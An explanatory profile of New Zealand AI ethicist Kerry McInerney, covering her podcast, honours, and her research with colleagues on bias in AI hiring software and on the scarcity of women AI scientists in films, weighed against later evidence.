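# Kerry McInerney's public commentary and recognition in AI ethics

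## Who Kerry McInerney is, where she speaks and what her honours recognise

Kerry McInerney is an AI ethicist from New Zealand who studies how artificial intelligence affects gender and racial inequality. She lectures in the School of Computer Science at the University of Auckland and previously worked at the University of Cambridge. She spends much of her working life explaining her subject to people outside universities, on radio, in podcasts and at conferences. She argues most often that software cannot strip gender and race out of hiring, that it matters who makes AI and whom films show making it, and that the public should resist both doom and hype. Until about 2022 she published as Kerry Mackereth. She did much of this work with Eleanor Drage, a colleague at Cambridge, so claims attributed to McInerney are often Drage's as well.

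### From gender studies to a computer science department

According to *Dr Kerry McInerney (née Mackereth)*, from the University of Cambridge Centre for Gender Studies, McInerney took her first degree in human, social and political sciences at Corpus Christi College, Cambridge, and then an MPhil and a doctorate in multi-disciplinary gender studies at the Centre. She stayed there as a postdoctoral researcher in gender and technology, then moved to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge's AI research centre, where she became a senior research fellow and co-chaired a project on AI and international relations with Haydn Belfield. While there, she also held a research fellowship at the AI Now Institute, an AI policy think tank in New York, and a visiting fellowship at University College London.

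*Kerry McInerney*, a page by her literary agency Greene & Heaton, traces her writing on race and technology to growing up multiracial in New Zealand in the 1990s and after. Recent event programmes also list her iwi (Māori tribe) as Ngāti Ruanui.

McInerney returned to New Zealand between September 2024 and about June 2026, but the exact date is unclear because several institutions have left old biographies online. The Centre for Science and Policy's *Dr Kerry McInerney* still lists her as a senior research fellow at Cambridge, a post she held in September 2024, when she co-wrote a report on academic podcasting. She had left it by about June 2026, when the University of Auckland interviewed her as a member of its computer science school in *Take 10 with... Kerry McInerney* and she said she had "previously worked" at Cambridge. (The interview is undated, but she mentions an event "last month"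 that took place in May 2026.) A conference biography from the Responsible Investment Association Australasia (RIAA), also titled *Dr Kerry McInerney*, lists her as an associate fellow at her old centre and puts the AI Now fellowship in the past.

### What an AI ethicist does, and what makes the approach feminist

AI ethics is the study of how AI systems affect people and societies, and of what makes their design and use acceptable. McInerney specialises in discrimination by gender and race, and studies what has to be in place before people can build and use AI without making things worse for groups that are already badly off. She told the University of Auckland that her work mixes desk research with more hands-on activity. For a new project on AI toys, with Amy Gaeta of the Leverhulme Centre, she planned to play with the toys and think about the risks that "cute" design poses for children.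 Another new project, with Karly Burch and Nicole Wegner, concerns where AI and nuclear technology meet. She also teaches AI ethics to computer science students, and she counts talks to schools, companies and community groups as part of the job.

A feminist approach to AI starts from questions about power, such as who controls a technology, whom it harms and whose knowledge shaped it. It covers gender alongside race and class, so it is much broader than a concern with women users or women engineers. McInerney gave an example on the BBC World Service in March 2024, in a programme that iono.fm's *Forward Thinking* summarises. A social media company may treat online harassment as a technical problem to be solved with better filters. She argued that tackling it requires understanding the social, political and psychological sides of harassment in the wider world, particularly harassment of women.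 In the same programme, she favoured small AI systems that suit a local culture over one-size-fits-all global ones.

A feminist reading can help researchers decide where to look for harm in a hiring tool, for example, but they still need evidence in each case to show that the harm is there.

### The Good Robot

Her longest-running public project is *The Good Robot*, a podcast on feminism, gender and technology that she and Drage founded in 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic. They ask their guests what good technology is, whether it is possible, and how feminism can help people work towards it. The University of Cambridge Centre for Gender Studies explains in *The Good Robot Podcast on Gender, Feminism and Technology* that the title is meant to provoke listeners into asking whose idea of "good" prevails when people talk about technology. Guests have included the media theorist Wendy Chun,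 the philosopher Rosi Braidotti and the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles. Christina Gaw, the donor after whom both hosts' research posts were named, first funded the podcast, and the German foundation Stiftung Mercator funded it later.

The show has two formats, which affect whose views a quotation represents. Most episodes are interviews, in which the argument generally belongs to the guest. In the "Hot Takes" episodes, the hosts talk to each other, often about their own research, so McInerney speaks for herself, though half of the conversation is Drage's. The hosts' statements are easy to misattribute. In The Good Robot's transcript of the opening trailer, Drage says "Feminism always asks questions about power", which sounds like a motto for both hosts. McInerney (as Mackereth) makes the more historical point that new technologies often build on much older patterns of inequality and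 exclusion.

The Centre for Gender Studies counted over 40,000 downloads of the podcast by November 2023, and Gates Cambridge, in *Why technology needs feminism* (2024), gave a figure of over 55,000 across more than 30 countries the following February. Downloads count files saved to a device, so they don't measure how many people listened. The fullest account of the audience comes from the hosts' own report of September 2024. In *Academic Podcasting*, Hernandes, McInerney and Drage found that about 32% of downloads came from the United Kingdom, 20% from the United States and 7% from Germany. Africa and South America accounted for about 1% each, although the show aims to leave nobody out of the conversation, and the report treats the gap as a real problem of access. Old episodes made up 57.5% of downloads in June 2024, the busiest month.

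The same report includes a survey of 30 listeners, which deserves less weight because the team recruited them through the podcast's own episodes, newsletters and social media, so they already liked the show. All of them rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 for how informative it was. Their reported uses of the show are more interesting than their ratings. Half of the 14 educators either used episodes in their teaching or knew somebody who did, and seven of the ten students had used the show in their classes.

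Celebrity Speakers, an agency that books McInerney for events, says on its page *Dr Kerry McInerney* that she co-hosted the podcast *The Good Robot* from 2021 to 2025. Pod Engine's undated directory entry, also titled *The Good Robot*, credits the show to both founders and lists 196 episodes.

The Centre for Science and Policy calls the podcast "award-winning" but names no award. The agency's profile, the Gates Cambridge article and McInerney's own biography in the podcasting report do not mention one either. The biography lists three honours, all for McInerney herself. It is safer to leave out "award-winning" until someone can identify the award.

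### Radio, guest interviews, stages and the press

McInerney reached BBC radio through New Generation Thinkers, a talent scheme for academics that chose her in 2023. That June she joined a discussion listed on podcast sites as BBC Radio 4's *Yellowface, AI and Asian stereotypes* (2023). She spoke about how AI gets things wrong and how people misuse it for racial profiling. The other guests were the novelist R. F. Kuang, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the curator Ghislaine Boddington. Her radio essay "From Algorithms to Oceans" followed in March 2024. On 24 March she appeared on a World Service programme about feminism and the internet, which Nuala McGovern presented before an audience at the Oxford Literary Festival.

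She has also been a guest on other people's podcasts, sometimes with Drage and sometimes alone. Their joint appearances include AIhub's *The Machine Ethics podcast* (2024), where they discussed whether good technology is possible and how regulation is being weakened, and a live recording for Futures Podcast's *Why Tech Needs Feminism w/ Dr. Eleanor Drage & Dr. Kerry McInerney*. Kanta Dihal joined them on OUPblog's *Digital dilemmas*, an Oxford University Press podcast. McInerney appeared alone on Cambridge Tech Podcast's *The Good Robot with co-editor Kerry McInerney*, about the book that grew out of the show, and SciBite's *AI ethics with Kerry McInerney*, about what an AI ethicist does. These solo interviews, her radio work and the Auckland interview are the best sources for views that can be attributed to her alone.

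McInerney speaks to a wider range of conference audiences than her academic field would suggest, including retail executives, Cambridge alumni and a symposium in Glasgow. RIAA's ten-minute *Keynote with Dr Kerry McInerney*, on Tuesday 22 September (the weekday fits 2026), was a guide to ethical AI for people in responsible investment. Celebrity Speakers offers seven talks by her, from an introduction to AI governance for businesses to the geopolitics of chip bans. The agency's page is advertising, so its phrase "internationally renowned" is weak evidence of her reputation, but its list of topics is a fair guide to what she is willing to speak about in public.

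McInerney interviewed the journalist Karen Hao at the Auckland Writers Festival on 16 May 2026. Hao's book *Empire of AI* follows the rise of OpenAI and, according to the festival, likens the AI industry to past colonial empires. McInerney called the event "an absolute blast", though this does not mean she endorses Hao's comparison.

McInerney's biographies mention the BBC, *The Guardian*, *Forbes*, *The Telegraph*, *The Register* and the *Daily Mail*. Much of this is reporters' coverage of research she did with others, above all a 2022 study of hiring software and a 2023 study of AI scientists in films. Drage's biography in the podcasting report cites coverage from four of the same outlets as attention to Drage's work, which is equally accurate. A news story about the research can quote McInerney, but a journalist chose the quotation and someone else wrote the headline. Coverage of one study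 by six outlets also adds no evidence for its findings. She also gives news organisations expert comment on AI in her own words, which they shorten to fit. None of her biographies mentions a signed opinion piece under either surname, though she may have written one.

### The honours

In 2022 McInerney appeared on the annual "100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics" list. Mia Shah-Dand, who runs the research firm Lighthouse3 in Oakland, California, created the list in 2018. According to the Global Resilience Institute's *Tina Eliassi-Rad Was Named One of the 100 Most Brilliant Women*, Shah-Dand wanted to rebut technology leaders who complained that they couldn't find accomplished, diverse women to hire. Her initiative, Women in AI Ethics, also runs an open online directory for recruiters and conference organisers.

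The initiative has published its procedure for the 2025 list, and the 2022 round may have differed in detail. Nominations closed in late December, and a committee of eight, including Shah-Dand, reviewed them in January. Committee members could not appear on the list. A candidate had to identify as a woman, work mainly on AI ethics, and actively promote both responsible AI and diversity. The committee gave priority to people from groups that the industry has marginalised, for example by race, disability, age, religion or region. It doesn't rank the hundred, and it says it is looking for "hidden figures and unknown voices" more than for influencers.

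A place on the list therefore means that people who know the field thought McInerney's work deserved more attention than it was getting. It also means that they approved of her advocacy, since advocacy is one of the conditions of entry. The honour is weak evidence on the questions her critics would raise, because a committee that selects for commitment to diversity will rarely pick somebody who thinks hiring software reduces bias, and the published criteria do not require checking a nominee's findings.

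The BBC scheme selects for something else. New Generation Thinkers is a partnership between the BBC and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, a public funder of research in the United Kingdom, and it began in November 2010, as Times Higher Education reported in *New Generation Thinkers anointed by BBC* (2015). In McInerney's year it was open to early-career researchers at eligible British institutions. Hundreds apply every year, according to Loughborough University's *Loughborough researcher chosen for BBC New Generation Thinkers*; sixty went on to workshops with BBC producers, and ten came out as Thinkers, with a year of mentoring and the chance to make an episode of *The Essay* for Radio 3. (The scheme has since shrunk. UKRI's *BBC and AHRC select New Generation Thinkers 2026* (2026) announced five academics, for Radio 4.)

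The competition was stiff and the judges included professional programme-makers, so her selection is good evidence that she can explain research to a general audience. It's also partly a cause of her visibility as well as a reward for it, because the prize is airtime. A producer at a workshop can't settle whether an argument survives expert criticism, which is a matter for journals and replications.

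Sources give her third honour different names. The Leverhulme Centre and Gates Cambridge list her as one of *Computing* magazine's "Rising Stars 30" for 2023. The Centre for Science and Policy calls the honour "30 Under 30", and Celebrity Speakers calls it "Rising Stars 30 under 30". These are almost certainly the same list, and McInerney's biography in the report she co-wrote uses "Rising Stars 30".

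In 2022 she was also shortlisted for three awards: Champion of Innovation at the Champion of Women awards, Technology and Digital at the Women of the Future awards, and Rising Star at the Women in Tech Excellence awards. She probably won none of them. After she had received her 2023 honours, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in *Kerry McInerney (Nee Mackereth)*, still described her as shortlisted for all three. So did her literary agency, which would have had good reason to mention a win.

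## Whether hiring software can remove gender and race

In October 2022 McInerney told BBC News that AI hiring tools "can't be trained to only identify job-related characteristics" and strip gender and race out of hiring. She was criticizing recruitment AI, which is software that screens, scores or ranks job applicants, and in particular the promise that it makes hiring fair by ignoring who the applicant is. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, relayed her comment to its members in *Study finds AI hiring tools don't reduce bias*. Newspapers and technology sites also ran the story, which gave McInerney her first wide press coverage.

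### What the 2022 paper examined

The claim comes from *Does AI Debias Recruitment?* (Drage and Mackereth, 2022), which she wrote with Drage while still publishing as Mackereth. They studied how three vendors advertise software that estimates a candidate's personality from a recorded interview. (HireVue, one of the three, had already stopped analysing video and now analysed candidates' words.) Retorio's website had 599 pages, HireVue's 579 and myInterview's 97, and together the firms offered nine white papers. They searched this material for "bias", "diversity", "race" and "gender", then closely read the passages they found. They also drew on a few other vendors, chiefly Censia, whose software can hide a candidate's name and gender from recruiters.

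Drage and Mackereth call two claims by vendors of hiring software misleading. The first is that the software assesses candidates objectively because it removes gender and race. The second is that this removal makes hiring fairer, helps clients meet their diversity goals and helps create a real meritocracy.

The paper is mainly a conceptual critique. It doesn't test the vendors' software or count who got hired, and it states that it is not a study of discriminatory outcomes. It can therefore show that vendors describe gender and race badly and offer thin support for large promises, but not that any particular product treats women worse than men.

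Some of the coverage did not make this distinction. In *AI tools to aid more diverse recruitment are ‘pseudoscience’, researchers say*, Landi (2022) wrote in *The Independent* that recruitment AI "is discriminating against people over random changes in clothing or lighting". Silicon Republic's *AI that promotes objectivity in recruitment is ‘pseudoscience’, study finds* (2022) described a study that had replicated a commercial model. Both reports merged the paper with a student project that the university publicised alongside it.

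The most quoted lines are from Drage, who accuses vendors in the University of Cambridge's press release of selling "snake oil" and of reducing race and gender to "insignificant data points". McInerney is more sympathetic to the buyers in the release, describing human resources teams that can no longer cope with the volume of applications and are "desperate for software to cut costs".

### From removable data to a uniform workforce

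Drage and Mackereth begin with how vendors try to debias hiring software, which means removing unfair differences between groups from its data or outputs. Censia's "anonymous mode", which recruiters can switch on and off, hides names, email addresses, profile links and gender. Retorio advertised models "blind to age, gender, or skin color". Drage and Mackereth object that these vendors treat gender and race as labels that software can remove to reveal the real candidate.

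They hold instead that gender and race are systems of power. A woman's gender, for example, has already affected the rest of her record. It may have influenced which subjects she took at school, whether she was promoted, how long she spent out of work after having children and how she talks about herself in an interview. All of those effects remain when an employer deletes her gender from the record.

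Computer scientists call such a trace a proxy, meaning data that reveals a trait someone has removed. The usual example is a CV-screening system that Amazon built and then abandoned. According to Cosmos' *AI recruitment tools are “automated pseudoscience” says Cambridge researchers*, the system marked down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's debating team".

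Hiring software favours applicants who resemble either the employer's description of an ideal candidate or the existing staff on whom the vendor trained the model. McInerney told The Register, in a comment that Silicon Republic reprinted, that models trained on past data are "re-iterating decisions made in the past, not the future". She added that this creates a feedback loop between a company's picture of a good employee and the criteria its software applies. The quoted words also appear in the joint paper, which credits the idea to Wendy Chun, who had made the point on the authors' podcast.

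If all of this holds, software sold as a way to increase diversity may make a workforce more uniform, though Drage and Mackereth expressly allow that such tools might help some firms recruit more diverse staff. They object to what they call technosolutionism, offering technical fixes for problems with social or institutional causes. A firm that buys debiasing software can put off dealing with unequal pay or harassment, and the people it recruits will then leave. On The Good Robot's *Hot Take* about the paper, McInerney said that hiring many people of colour without finding out why they don't stay is "really pointless".

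Later research has tested the paper's premises about proxies and past data. Its argument that software helps create the traits it claims to detect is harder to defend. The authors base this partly on the physicist and feminist theorist Karen Barad's reading of quantum-eraser experiments, but experiments on particles can't settle whether a video interview measures conscientiousness. The authors also pass quickly over a difference between vendors. Retorio said that it compared average personality scores across groups and would adjust its data if it found a gap. This statistical correction depends on knowing people's gender and race, so the objection to removing gender and race labels doesn't really apply to it.

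McInerney added her own objection on the podcast. She said that stripping candidates down to neutral data points is impossible, and that people don't necessarily want it, because her experiences as a woman of colour are a large part of her work. Plenty of applicants surely agree, but someone who keeps being refused interviews because of a foreign-sounding name might welcome the anonymity. McInerney offers no evidence about which feeling is more common.

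### The Personality Machine

The student project was the Personality Machine, a website that Cambridge computer science undergraduates built with the two researchers. It estimates a person's scores on the "big five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extroversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) from a picture of their face. Changes in expression, clothing, lighting or background could produce very different scores. Drage said on the podcast that the scores for one photograph of her shifted after she changed only its brightness and contrast.

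Drage explained to listeners that annotators look at images of people and give each one a personality score, and such models learn to predict the score an annotator would give. Euan Ong, one of the students, said in the University of Cambridge's release that these models often learn accidental patterns, such as a link between personality and the brightness of the picture.

Ong also called it a "toy version" of the models that the students believed companies use, so while it shows that a model of this general type can respond to things unrelated to character, it can't show how often a commercial product does. Nor does it show bias against women or minorities, because bad lighting can lower anybody's score. Unreliability is a good reason not to buy the software, but it's a different fault from unfairness.

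Drage and Mackereth cite a 2021 trial of Retorio's software by journalists at Bavarian Broadcasting. Glasses lowered an actor's conscientiousness score, and a bookshelf in the background raised another test subject's considerably. A headscarf lowered the neuroticism score, which most employers would presumably count in the candidate's favour. Drage and Mackereth accept that the trial did not prove racial bias.

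McInerney also criticises face-reading on historical grounds. She traces it to Katherine Blackford, an early twentieth-century pioneer of human resources who claimed to judge workers by their faces, and to the wider pseudoscience of reading character from features and skulls. She pointed out that a human recruiter who rejected somebody for looking "really neurotic" would be reported to HR. She also said that an audit had shown HireVue's video analysis to be unreliable or pseudoscientific. In her own paper, the claim is only that HireVue dropped the feature after an external audit.

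### How a deleted trait comes back

Hiring software can produce unequal results for women and men without any data on gender. Suppose that 100 women and 100 men apply for a job, all equally able to do it, and the employer deletes gender from every application. Forty of the women and ten of the men have a gap in their careers. The software rejects everyone with a gap, so it passes 60% of the women and 90% of the men, a ratio of 0.67.

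Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, describe a rule of thumb in US employment practice: a group's selection rate may call for investigation if it is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. The example meets both conditions, since the ratio is 0.67 and the difference is about 4.9 standard errors, above the 1.96 needed for significance. At least 72 women would have to pass for the employer to reach four-fifths. Falling short doesn't make the employer guilty, because the law also considers whether the employer's rule serves a real business need.

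An auditor could swap a woman's name for a man's on any application in this example and get the same decision. The disparity appears only when somebody counts the results by gender, which requires the data the employer deleted. Once the employer finds the disparity, it can return the ratio to 1 simply by dropping the rule about gaps. A trained model is harder to fix because it may spread the same effect over many weak signals.

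### Objections and later evidence

Silicon Republic and Cosmos printed no reply from a vendor, so the industry's side has to come from its own publications. Drage and Mackereth quote HireVue's claim that "unconscious bias compounds at every step of the traditional hiring process" and that software removes inconsistent human judgement. Censia's marketing team, by contrast, admitted that anonymous mode "can't eliminate bias".

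HireVue is right that human recruiters can be biased. In the largest field experiment on American employers, researchers sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 big companies. The companies called back applicants with distinctively white names 1.6 percentage points more often than equally qualified applicants with distinctively Black names. McInerney concedes the appeal of a tool that can't detect what a prejudiced recruiter would notice, but she argues that human interviewers can be generous. HR managers told her and Drage that they could tell when a nervous candidate was about to reach a good answer, and that software had rejected people with unusual careers, such as time in the Navy. But discretion also lets recruiters favour people like themselves, and the 2022 paper doesn't compare software with the humans it would replace.

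A stronger reply is that firms can measure group differences and reduce them, as the vendor pymetrics tried to do. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each job, pymetrics trained a model on the game results of at least 50 current employees, and it aimed to debias every model. Its own researchers reported no group differences large enough to prompt scrutiny under US rules.

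Bommasani and colleagues obtained the company's decisions from December 2018 to December 2022, covering about 3.4 million applicants and 1,746 positions. They confirmed the company's result when they pooled all the jobs. The software recommended 52.5% of applications from Black candidates and 58.3% of those from white candidates, a ratio of 0.90. But US guidelines call for testing each job separately. When the researchers did this, 10.6% of positions failed the four-fifths test for Black applicants and 5.3% failed it for Asian applicants. About a quarter of all applications from Black candidates went to positions that failed.

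This study is the strongest evidence for McInerney's claim. Disparities appeared even though the vendor was trying to prevent them and the games contained no overt demographic information. However, the main results concern race, so they support her on gender only by analogy, and they come from a single vendor. They also slightly support her opponents, because a position-by-position audit did find the problem, and most positions passed.

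In the same data, among people who applied for ten positions, the software rejected 4% for all ten, more than chance would predict. McInerney and Drage worried about one firm's staff becoming more alike. When many firms buy from one vendor, they can also all reject the same people.

Findings about personality games or video interviews may not apply to large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which employers now use to read CVs. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence on proxies in these models. The researchers wrote 100 CVs without names for jobs in Singapore, then made 4,000 variants that differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. Language models could infer gender from these details with scores of 0.91 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect. When 18 models scored the CVs for a shortlist, versions that suggested a man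 ranked above versions that suggested a woman in all four ethnic groups. In head-to-head comparisons, however, the female versions did better among Indian and Malay candidates. The researchers deliberately chose stereotyped details, such as baking and custom-built computers, so the experiment shows that anonymised CVs can reveal gender but doesn't estimate how much discrimination happens in practice.

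Recent evidence gives less support to McInerney's remark about repeating past decisions. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 language models pairs of applications that differed only in the candidate's name. The one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points and male names by 1.9, consistent with the feedback-loop account. No later model significantly favoured white or male names. Most leaned slightly towards Black and female names, by up to 3.0 and 5.8 points respectively, and GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no detectable gap on race or gender. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' later training of the models explains the change. Her remark therefore fits software trained on one firm's past hires better than general-purpose models.

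The most direct challenge to the word "can't" comes from Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They found that telling a model to ignore race and gender worked in simple tests, but when they added realistic details about the company, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. They then tried changing the model's internal activity instead. To find the direction in which a model represents race or gender, they averaged its activity over inputs about each group and took the difference between the two averages. As the model processed each CV, they moved its activity along that direction to the midpoint between the groups. The gaps usually fell below 1 percentage point and always stayed below 2.5, even when the only clue to race was a college affiliation.

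So McInerney's statement is too strong if it means that nobody can stop a model from reacting to signs of gender. But Karvonen and Marks, like Gao and colleagues, compared applications with the same qualifications and work history, so a model could pass their tests perfectly and still reject everyone with a career gap. Her claim still holds in the sense illustrated by the worked example, that treating identical CVs equally does not produce equal results when gender has already made people's CVs different.

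### What the law now requires

When the paper came out, the European Union's draft AI Act classed hiring software as high risk. The Act is now law and keeps that classification, but Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that a new regulation has delayed the main duties attached to it from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties, which include risk management, data governance and human oversight, haven't changed. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and complains that the EU has merely bought itself time.

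Some reports, including the Brussels Times' *EU to regulate AI hiring, human oversight mandatory from 2026* (2026), from late August, still give the old date. The Brussels Times also reports that the Act bans AI tools that infer emotions, stress levels or personality traits and then give people numerical scores. That is a loose summary of the law, but if the ban covers personality scores on their own, the EU has outlawed the kind of product that Drage and McInerney examined.

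McInerney has called for a meaningful right to opt out, so that any candidate can refuse assessment by AI without being penalised. This would help a disabled applicant whom a video tool misreads, but it would do little about the career-gap problem, because individual applicants cannot see a pattern that appears only in aggregate data.

The US federal government withdrew its guidance on AI hiring in January 2025, but Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* notes that discrimination law did not change. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, a large supplier of screening software, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. The court has not yet decided whether the claims are true. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, but according to Bommasani and colleagues, the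 city's official example seems to pool the results for every job and employer. Such an audit would have given pymetrics its ratio of 0.90 and missed every position that failed.

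## Who is shown making AI, and why she says it matters

In February 2023, four months after the hiring study first put McInerney in the newspapers, they covered her research on film. *Who Makes AI?*, which she wrote with Stephen Cave, Kanta Dihal and Drage, counted the fictional scientists and engineers who create AI on screen and found that only nine of the 116 (8%) were female. The four argue that such films help to keep women out of AI, and that an industry short of women may make products that fail women. The count tests neither effect, so both claims depend on other people's research.

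### How the researchers chose and coded the films

The researchers started with 1,413 films from 1920 to 2020 that had earned a lot of money or won prizes. Barker explains in *How do you picture AI scientists?* that they drew on lists in publications such as *The Guardian*, *Science* and *Wired UK*, and used revenue as a rough measure of how many people saw a film. They defined AI as autonomous technology, so they included *Metropolis* and *The Terminator* but not Frankenstein films. This left 142 films, of which 86 showed or mentioned at least one maker of AI. The researchers coded each maker's gender from the pronouns in the film.

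Of the 107 male figures among the 116, 88 are men, ten are robots, aliens, animals or AIs, and nine are corporations with men in charge. The nine female figures are seven women, an alien, and an emoji that runs a company. Counting only humans hardly changes the result, since seven of the 95 are women, or about 7%.

The authors put women's share of the real AI workforce at 22% and conclude that films are even more male than the industry. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets a hundred years of films against a recent workforce. The earliest woman in the sample is Frau Farbissina in *Austin Powers* (1997), so the female share in films since then must be higher than the overall 8%.

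No woman was the sole director of any of the 142 films, and women co-directed two, *Captain Marvel* and *Jupiter Ascending*. The researchers classified directors by how they presented themselves when each film came out. Lana and Lilly Wachowski, who are transgender women, made the three *Matrix* films before either had publicly transitioned. If the researchers had used the sisters' gender today, they would have counted four films directed only by women.

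### What happens to the women on screen

Five of the nine rank below a man. Frau Farbissina, Dr Susan Calvin in *I, Robot* and Ava in *The Machine* work for men, while Evelyn Caster in *Transcendence* is a male genius's wife and Dr Brenda Bradford in *Inspector Gadget* is a male genius's daughter. (The report's summary gives four, and the press release repeated it.)

*Transcendence* gets the most detailed discussion. Evelyn and her husband Will both have doctorates, and she knows his work well enough to take apart the AI system he built and reuse it to hold his mind. But when a fan asks "Dr Caster" for an autograph, he means only Will, and Evelyn goes on stage only to introduce him. At the end she sacrifices herself to shut him down.

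In a post on their journal's blog, Cave and colleagues count four women who sacrifice themselves or are sacrificed by the plot. In their report, they count three, leaving out Evelyn although they describe her sacrifice. Nathan Bateman, the inventor in *Ex Machina*, also dies, but the report has no matching count for the men, so it can't show that these films treat women scientists more harshly than men.

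The men are much more likely to be portrayed as geniuses. The researchers coded 38 of the 116 makers as geniuses, and 37 of those were male. In 19 films a male creator builds a human-like AI to satisfy a wish, such as replacing someone he has lost, making an ideal lover or copying himself. (The press release gives this as 22% of the male scientists, but 19 is 22% of the 86 films.) In the University of Cambridge's *Cinema has helped 'entrench' gender inequality in AI*, McInerney said of these plots that cinema has long used AI stories "to perpetuate male fantasies", including "womb envy" (a man's wish to create life by himself) and the wish to construct "obedient women".

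The rest of the public argument came mostly from her co-authors. In the release, Dihal warned that the stereotype could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, Cave criticised the idea of genius, and Drage connected the shortage of women with discriminatory products. Dihal also gave the interviews to *The Guardian* and *The Telegraph*, according to the University of Cambridge's *'Who makes AI?', co-authored by Dr Kanta Dihal, attracts media attention*. McInerney co-authored the whole argument, but quotations in this coverage about careers or biased products are probably not hers.

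### From films to careers

The argument works only if films change people's ideas about who belongs in AI. The authors rely on Steinke (2017), who concluded in *Adolescent Girls' STEM Identity Formation and Media Images of STEM Professionals* that popular media had "both created and perpetuated" a stereotype of women as rarer and less talented in science and engineering. Her evidence includes counts of women scientists on television, but these don't establish what viewers came to believe. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, the experts named science fiction as the strongest influence on public ideas of AI, but this was their opinion, and their main example was killer robots rather than the gender of scientists.

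Several studies that Cave and colleagues cite have found that people associate brilliance with men, but people could have learnt this at school or at home rather than from films. Film-makers also copy the industry they see, so you can't tell from a resemblance between the screen and the workforce which affected the other.

There is better evidence that such ideas affect women's ambitions. The paper cites a 2018 study by Lin Bian and colleagues, in which women showed less interest in an opportunity when its description stressed brilliance. These experiments are evidence of a causal effect, and they fit the finding about geniuses. But the participants read descriptions rather than watching films, and their loss of interest in a hypothetical opportunity doesn't show that they would choose a different career.

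The surveys are weaker evidence. In the most quoted one, 63% of women working in science, technology, engineering or mathematics said that Dana Scully, the scientist in the television series *The X Files*, was their role model. These women had already entered their fields, so their answers can't show whether Scully brought them there. The authors' blog post nevertheless describes her as "a reason they went into science". Scully also doesn't work on AI. In another survey, of 1,000 women, only 18% named "perceptions" as the main thing that puts women off working in technology.

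Films might also influence people already in the industry. Women's Agenda's *Only 8 per cent of AI professionals depicted in film are women* reports the researchers' suggestion that managers may come to see men as a better "cultural fit", and that colleagues may be hostile to women. Either could keep women out even if films had no effect on girls' career plans. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the film study has no data on managers.

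### Women's share of AI jobs in 2026

A LinkedIn analysis of about 15,000 companies in 27 countries found that women held 27% of AI roles at AI companies and 31% at other companies (Carrier Management, 2026). According to The Persistent, LinkedIn counts a firm as an AI company if at least a tenth of its jobs are explicitly AI-related. Women held 13% of executive posts at these companies.

Women made up 26% of hires into US jobs requiring AI skills in 2025, according to *Women only accounted for 26% of hires in jobs with AI skills* (Burleigh, 2026). They were 20% of heads of AI and 18% of "members of technical staff", a title that AI labs often give to researchers and engineers. The average advertised salary was around $177,000 for AI jobs, compared with about $80,000 for other jobs.

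The overall shares of 26% to 31% are higher than the film study's 22%, but they don't show that women's share has grown. CXOToday's *Shocking gender gap exists in AI sector, shows WEF report* gives the same 22% figure from an earlier World Economic Forum report. That report also used LinkedIn data, but the two analyses may define an AI job differently.

### Whether more women would make the products fairer

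The authors cite Caroline Criado Perez's book *Invisible Women* for the claim that male-dominated industries make products that fail women. Verdict repeats one of the book's best-known examples, that women in a car crash are 47% more likely than men to be seriously injured and 17% more likely to die. Criado Perez blames crash-test dummies modelled on men's bodies. The figures compare drivers and passengers, not design teams, so they can't show that hiring more women engineers would have prevented the harm.

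Gendered Innovations' *Engineering Innovation Processes* describes a plausible mechanism: designers build for users who resemble themselves, which can produce a "male default" when most designers are men. It also warns that designing for "everybody" can have the same result, and a mixed team could make that mistake too.

If an AI company doubled its share of women engineers but kept the same customers, deadlines and sales targets, some faults would probably disappear because someone would now notice them. The usual example for race is a soap dispenser that fails to detect dark skin. Someone with dark skin would find the fault on the first try, and the manufacturer would have every reason to fix it.

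*A feeling for the algorithm* (2024) uses the dispenser to defend diversity in AI, but criticizes advocates of diversity for seldom explaining how it would solve ethical problems. It proposes that people with different expertise can discover things together that none of them would discover alone, as long as they can communicate across those differences, which implies that hiring women achieves little if nobody listens to them.

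Faults that make money are harder to remove. If a hiring tool's customers want quick rejections, an engineer who notices that it penalises career gaps still has to persuade her manager to sell a slower product. She may also get no credit for trying. Partnership on AI's *After the Offer*, a study of why people leave AI teams, found that minoritised staff do a disproportionate share of the work of changing a company's culture, usually without professional reward. Its recommendations include diversifying leadership and changing the values companies act on.

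So more women would probably make some products fairer, even if business aims stayed the same. But none of this evidence compares similar firms with more and fewer women, and it can't be used to estimate how large the improvement would be.

Cave and colleagues want more than a higher number of women scientists on screen. In their blog post, they call for films to portray women as leaders in AI and for "an end to on-screen misogyny". The one female chief executive in their sample is Smiler, the villain of *The Emoji Movie*. Portraying more women as leaders doesn't settle the question about companies, however, because a real woman in charge of an AI firm would still answer to its investors. In her feminist approach, McInerney asks who controls a technology, which is a more demanding test than who works on it. A firm could employ equal numbers of women and men at every level and still give the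 people judged by its software no say in whether it is used.

### Feminised assistants

McInerney also speaks about the gender that companies give to machines. She was a guest with the linguist Deborah Tannen and Lisa Yaszek on The Colin McEnroe Show's *Why do AI voice assistants default to female voices?*, which the producers presented as a discussion of how AI reinforces gender biases and how popular culture has contributed. Her remark about films in which men build obedient women fits this theme. AIhub's *The Good Robot Podcast* (2023) lists "the sexy fembot problem in Hollywood film" among the subjects that she and Drage discuss in their own episodes.

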